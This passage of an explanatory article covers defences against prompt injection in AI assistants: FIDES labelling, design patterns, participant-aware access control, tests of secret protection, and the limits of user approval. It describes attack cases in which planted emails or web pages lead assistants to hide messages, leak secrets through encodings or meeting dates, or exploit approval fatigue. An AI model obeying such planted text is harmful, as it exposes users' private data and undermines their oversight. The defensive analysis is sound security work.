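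### Why detection can't give a guarantee

Microsoft prefers defences that can guarantee a particular attack fails (deterministic) to those that only make it less likely to succeed (probabilistic). But it says detecting planted instructions deterministically is an unsolved research problem.

One obstacle is that you can't tell from the text alone whether an instruction is legitimate. That depends on who wrote it and, as *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out, on the application that reads it.

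In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) is "deeply suspicious" of guardrail products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways. Microsoft says it doesn't rely on blocking every injection, and compares its approach to the protections in ordinary software that stop attackers from exploiting a memory bug.

### Three conditions for a leak

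Willison advises users never to combine the three conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents theft by planted instructions, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions or no way to receive the data.

Some leaks happen without an attacker, however. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user called Alex who asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. The assistant might answer Marco with the numbers from Priya's email. A perfect injection detector would not prevent this, because nobody planted an instruction. Keeping other people's emails away from the assistant would prevent it, but the assistant would then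 have nothing to answer.

Blocking every route by which data can leave is also difficult. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless", since even a link for the user to click can carry data. Removing the assistant's access to private data prevents theft but not other harm. In Gray Swan's competition, a planted email made an assistant hide an urgent message from its user without sending anything out.

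The conditions also don't have to hold at the same time. *SPA* (2026) studies assistants that keep material from one request to the next, which allows a delayed attack. An assistant might save a planted instruction on Monday, when it has no private data in its context, and follow it on Thursday, when it does. A system that checks each request separately would miss the connection.

### How FIDES labels data

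Information-flow control is an established computer security technique that uses labels to track where data came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to assistants in a system called FIDES. Ordinary software outside the model stores and checks the labels, so an attacker can't change a label by persuading the model.

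Each piece of data has two labels. The trust label is "trusted" or "untrusted", depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with the data. The secrecy label can be a list of the people who may read the data.

The assistant works in a loop. The model proposes a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox, and the software runs it and returns the result to the model. FIDES labels each result and passes the labels on to anything the assistant derives from it. If it combines item *x*, which the people in *R*ₓ may read, with item *y*, which the people in *R*ᵧ may read, the permitted readers of the combination are

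*R*ₓ ∩ *R*ᵧ,

meaning the people on both lists. The combination is trusted only if both items are. The model's output inherits the labels of everything in its prompt, because the software can't tell precisely which parts influenced it.

Before each tool call, the software can apply two rules:

- Trust: the assistant may take an action with real consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision.
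- Secrecy: the assistant may send a text only if every recipient is on the list of people who may read it.

With these rules alone, a single outside email would make the rest of the conversation untrusted and block most actions. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables. The main model sees only a variable's name and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the contents, a second model with no access to tools reads them and puts its answer in another variable. This builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

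Sometimes the main model needs information from an email, such as whether the sender wants a meeting, before it can decide what to do. FIDES can then limit the second model's answer to yes or no. An attacker may still be able to change that answer, but can't use it to pass an instruction to the main model.

### An outside email and a confidential file

Suppose a purchasing manager asks the assistant to compare a supplier's offer with a confidential file of competitors' prices and send the comparison to the finance director. FIDES would assign the following labels.

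| Material | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Manager, supplier |
| Price file | Trusted | Manager, finance director |
| Comparison based on the email and file | Untrusted | Manager |

The manager is the only person on both lists, so only the manager may read the comparison.

If the supplier's email contains instructions to send the prices back to the supplier, both rules block the message, however the email is worded. The decision to send it came from untrusted text, and the supplier isn't a permitted reader.

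Without variables, the same rules would block the manager's own request. The model would have read the supplier's email before deciding to write to the finance director, so the decision would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email in a variable, so the main model chooses the action and the recipient from the manager's request alone. The second model writes the comparison. A company's policy can then require a trusted decision and recipient but accept untrusted text in the message body.

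Sending the comparison would still break the secrecy rule, because the finance director never received the supplier's email. Depending on the policy, the software would block the message or ask the manager to approve it. If the supplier had copied in the finance director, the director would also be a permitted reader, and the assistant could send the comparison without asking.

The comparison may still be inaccurate, because the supplier's text could cause the second model to make the offer look cheaper than it is. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could, for instance, make the assistant send an empty summary. A stricter policy could require the message's text to be trusted too, but then the assistant couldn't send any summaries of outside email.

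### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Both FIDES and a basic assistant ran on GPT-4o. Without the two rules, the basic assistant carried out 152 attacks and FIDES carried out 21. With the rules on, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with the rules on, but the researchers excluded them after reviewing its results by hand. Across all the systems, the excluded cases included actions that the software had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed a text without causing a forbidden action. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but planted text may still have had some effect.

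The labels in this test were also better than a company could expect, because the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to decide which data to trust without knowing where an attack will come from.

The table shows how many ordinary tasks each system completed when there was no attack. The last row is a simple average of the four.

| Tasks | Basic assistant, no rules | Basic assistant, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
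|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic assistant that follows the same rules. Its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected assistant. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model than the one used for those results, its lead over the basic assistant with rules doubled to 16%, and it completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old by now, and current ones would probably make fewer of the mistakes that made FIDES fail tasks, such as confusing the names of variables.

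A better model can't recover every lost task. Many banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because an honest bill and a fraudulent one would have the same labels. In 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, the right actions depended on what the assistant found in the data, compared with 5% of workspace tasks. An assistant that mostly summarises and forwards would therefore lose fewer tasks than one that processes incoming requests.

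### What the proof leaves out

The formal guarantee in FIDES covers data that the assistant sends directly. An outsider who can see which tools the assistant uses, and in what order, may still infer something about secret data. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because one that also prevented such inferences would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret.

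*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out this gap and the option of exempting short answers such as yes or no, an option Costa and colleagues didn't use in their tests. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 20 can identify one value among more than a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A company that allows the exemption would need to limit the number of answers as well as their length.

A product can also adopt the idea without gaining the protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version of CaMeL, a related system, on agents that run commands on a computer. It did not measurably improve security across five models, each tested on 200 combinations of attack and task. The result applies only to that adaptation, but it is a good reason to test a finished product even if its design comes with a proof.

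### Six ways to restrict an assistant

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose assistant can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building assistants that can do less. Their principle is that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences, and they describe six designs that apply it.

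| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the contents of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
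| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads outside text | Change the text that the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Change the data that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence which data the system fetches, if it is in the request |

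The action selector offers the most security and the least flexibility. It suits a customer service chatbot that gives people a link to their last order, but it can't summarise an email, because the model never reads emails.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply three defences to an email assistant: user approval, a fixed plan and the dual LLM design. Suppose the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss. With a fixed plan, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then writing to the boss's address. An outsider's calendar invitation can't add a recipient, but it can alter the email's contents.

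A fixed plan gives less protection when the user is replying to the attacker, because the attacker is then the correct recipient. Hidden text in the attacker's email could make the assistant look for more confidential material and conceal it in the reply. The dual LLM design has a similar weakness, since the model that drafts the reply may hold private data and has also read the attacker's text.

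### When the user is entitled to the data

Slack and Copilot retrieve only what the signed-in user may open. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), who work at Microsoft, show in *Position* why this doesn't prevent leaks. In their example, Bob sends Alice an email with hidden instructions, and Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant searches her mailbox, finds that a confidential project earned $7 million, and drafts a reply that suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it, and Bob learns the revenue from the date.

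The permission check worked, because Alice is entitled to see the figure. Her review of the draft didn't help, and a filter for financial data would have found only a date.

Bhatt and colleagues propose participant-aware access control, which checks the permissions of everyone in the exchange. If *P* is the set of participants and *S*(*d*) is the set of people who may read document *d*, the assistant may use the document only if

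*P* ⊆ *S*(*d*),

meaning that every participant may read it. Bob may not read the revenue report, so the model never receives it and can't leak it in any code. If Alice copies in a third person, that person's permissions count too. In a shared document, the rule covers everyone who can read the document.

FIDES might not stop this leak, because it normally checks labels before a tool call and treats text shown to the user as harmless. Alice could therefore send the draft herself without triggering a check. Participant-aware control applies earlier, before the model writes anything.

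This restriction would severely limit what the assistant could use when writing to outsiders, who can open few of a company's files. In a reply to a customer, it could use the customer's earlier emails with the company but not an internal note about the customer's problem. Bhatt and colleagues would let Alice approve an exception when the assistant is only drafting, but would exclude any document the recipient can't open when the assistant sends messages by itself.

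This retrieval rule is still a proposal, but Microsoft has put a related rule into Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on a company's own documents. People may use a model only if they can open every document it was trained on. The software looks for a group of people and a set of documents such that everyone in the group can open everything in the set, so adding documents usually means excluding people. Both rules also rely on correct permissions, and many companies give staff more access than they need.

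### Four ways to protect a secret

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested confidentiality instructions, inspection of outgoing content, lists of permitted destinations and isolation of the secret. The researchers gave an assistant an invented secret and asked it to summarise a web page. The assistant had a tool for sending data, but its instructions allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted server. The tool recorded what the assistant tried to send without sending it. The researchers ran each trial with a clean page and a manipulated one, and counted an attack as successful only if the secret leaked with the manipulated page but not with the clean one.

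GPT-4o resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the researchers reworded one of them to look like a routine part of the task, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials. The success rate varied greatly with the wording, but an attacker who tried three versions of one effective attack would have succeeded about 96% of the time.

The table shows the results for the defences. In the inspection rows, the attacks also asked the model to disguise the secret by encoding it.

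| Defence | Model | Leaks |
|---|---|---:|
| No confidentiality instruction | GPT-4o | 38.1% |
| Ordinary confidentiality instruction | GPT-4o | 31.9% |
| Instruction that lists forbidden behaviours | GPT-4o | 48.8% |
| The same list, plus a ban on sending the secret in any form | GPT-4o | 0% |
| Inspection for the exact secret | GPT-4o | 50.0% |
| Inspection that decodes known encodings: expected encodings | GPT-4o | 0% |
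| Inspection that decodes known encodings: new encodings | GPT-4o | 33.3% |
| No defence | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% |
| Separate channel for outside text | Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a published training method against injection | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% |
| List of permitted destinations | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |
| Isolation of the secret | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% |

The smaller differences mean little, because two runs of the same setup gave leak rates of 31.9% and 40.0%. Rahman and Kim tested the separate channel and SecAlign only once each, so they don't claim that either increased the leak rate.

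The broad ban worked, but leaks returned when the researchers removed the words "in any form". This defence relies on the model recognising that the ban covers each new trick. Inspection has a similar weakness, because the software has to recognise the secret in whatever form the model sends it. Inspecting for the exact secret barely reduced the success rate of these attacks, which was 56.7% without inspection.

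The last two defences don't have to recognise anything. An allow-list blocks any message to an address that isn't on a list of permitted destinations, whatever the message contains. Isolation splits the work between two models. One chooses the actions without seeing the web page, and the other reads the page but has no access to the secret.

The allow-list's leak rate was necessarily 0% because the test didn't count sending the secret to a permitted server as a leak. Isolation also prevents most leaks by design. For openly worded attacks against isolation, Rahman and Kim report 0 leaks in 100 trials in one place and 1 in 100 in another. With isolation, the assistant summarised nine of ten clean pages satisfactorily, but summarising is an easy case because the assistant can plan its actions without reading the page.

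The assistant made only one decision per trial, and both models are old. A real assistant might try again after a block or split the secret across several messages.

### Allowed destinations that forward data

An allow-list controls only the first server that receives the data, so it fails if an approved service passes the data on, as happened in EchoLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks.

The secrecy rule in FIDES similarly assumes that the record of who can read a message is accurate. A message to a mailing list may pass the check because every listed member is a permitted reader, yet still reach a contractor because one member's mailbox forwards everything automatically. The record can also be too narrow. Costa and colleagues took the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, but note that someone may have shared it more widely, in which case the label is too strict and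 blocks harmless messages.

### The work of labelling

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers building their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes several drawbacks. Developers have to label each data source themselves, and FIDES treats any source they forget to label as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a tool that fetches email, FIDES would let instructions planted in a message through as if the company had written them. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

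Once an agent reads one untrusted item, the rest of its work in that run is also labeled untrusted unless the developer removes the item or hides it in a variable. Hiding it requires an extra call to a second model, which adds cost and delay.

A company could reduce the number of blocks by marking documents as trusted once they pass an injection classifier. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn against weakening the guarantee. If the classifier missed an injection, the document would carry a trusted label, and the deterministic rules would let the injected instructions through.

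### The limits of human approval

Microsoft asks for the user's consent when it can't adequately detect or block a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this works reasonably well for someone at a desk who expects the assistant to send an email, but less well for someone listening to a draft on a smartwatch. They also warn against skipping approval for messages to colleagues, because even though these messages keep data inside the company, a manipulated assistant could use one to get a colleague to ignore a security alert.

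People also stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with users' files, and finds that the burden of reviewing actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

Careful reviewers may still disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged the risk of 125 agent actions, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Google DeepMind work cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) anticipates that attackers could also exploit reviewers by deliberately causing approval fatigue or by giving a harmful action a harmless-looking summary.

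Labels can reduce the number of approval requests. In the example with Marco, Microsoft would ask Alex to approve the reply only because it would reveal information to someone who didn't have it, and the request could name Marco. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that developers should judge deterministic defences by how much an assistant can do without human help, as well as by how many tasks it completes.

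But if the software turns every blocked action into a request for approval, the guarantee depends on how carefully the user reviews each request. Developers who use FIDES can have it either block an action or ask the user for approval. Blocking is safer for an action that should never happen, such as sending a password file to a public website.

### The case for layers

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises companies to assume that some attacks will succeed and to combine probabilistic and deterministic defences, because no single defence is enough. Later layers can limit the damage from an attack that gets past the first, and a company can update individual layers as attacks change. Microsoft lists complexity, slower responses, false positives and continuing expense among the drawbacks.

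This argument is strongest where deterministic defences have nothing to check. FIDES can't check whether a summary is faithful to its source, but a detector might catch the planted text that distorted it. In Rahman and Kim's experiments, a separate detector flagged all 80 pages with reworded attacks and none of the clean ones, although the researchers had told it what kind of instruction to look for. Detectors also alert a security team to attempted attacks, even those that another layer would have stopped.

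The argument is weaker when a vendor uses it to justify leaving an exit route open, because closing the route also protects against messages that pass every filter.

### Toxic content

None of these designs addresses toxic content, because they track where text came from and who may read it, not what it means. If an employee posts a slur in a channel, they would let an assistant repeat it in a summary for other members of that channel, who could already read the original. A manager's request to rank staff by how likely they are to take parental leave would also pass every check if it used only files the manager may open. For these cases a company still depends on content filters and the model's training, neither of which can guarantee a result.
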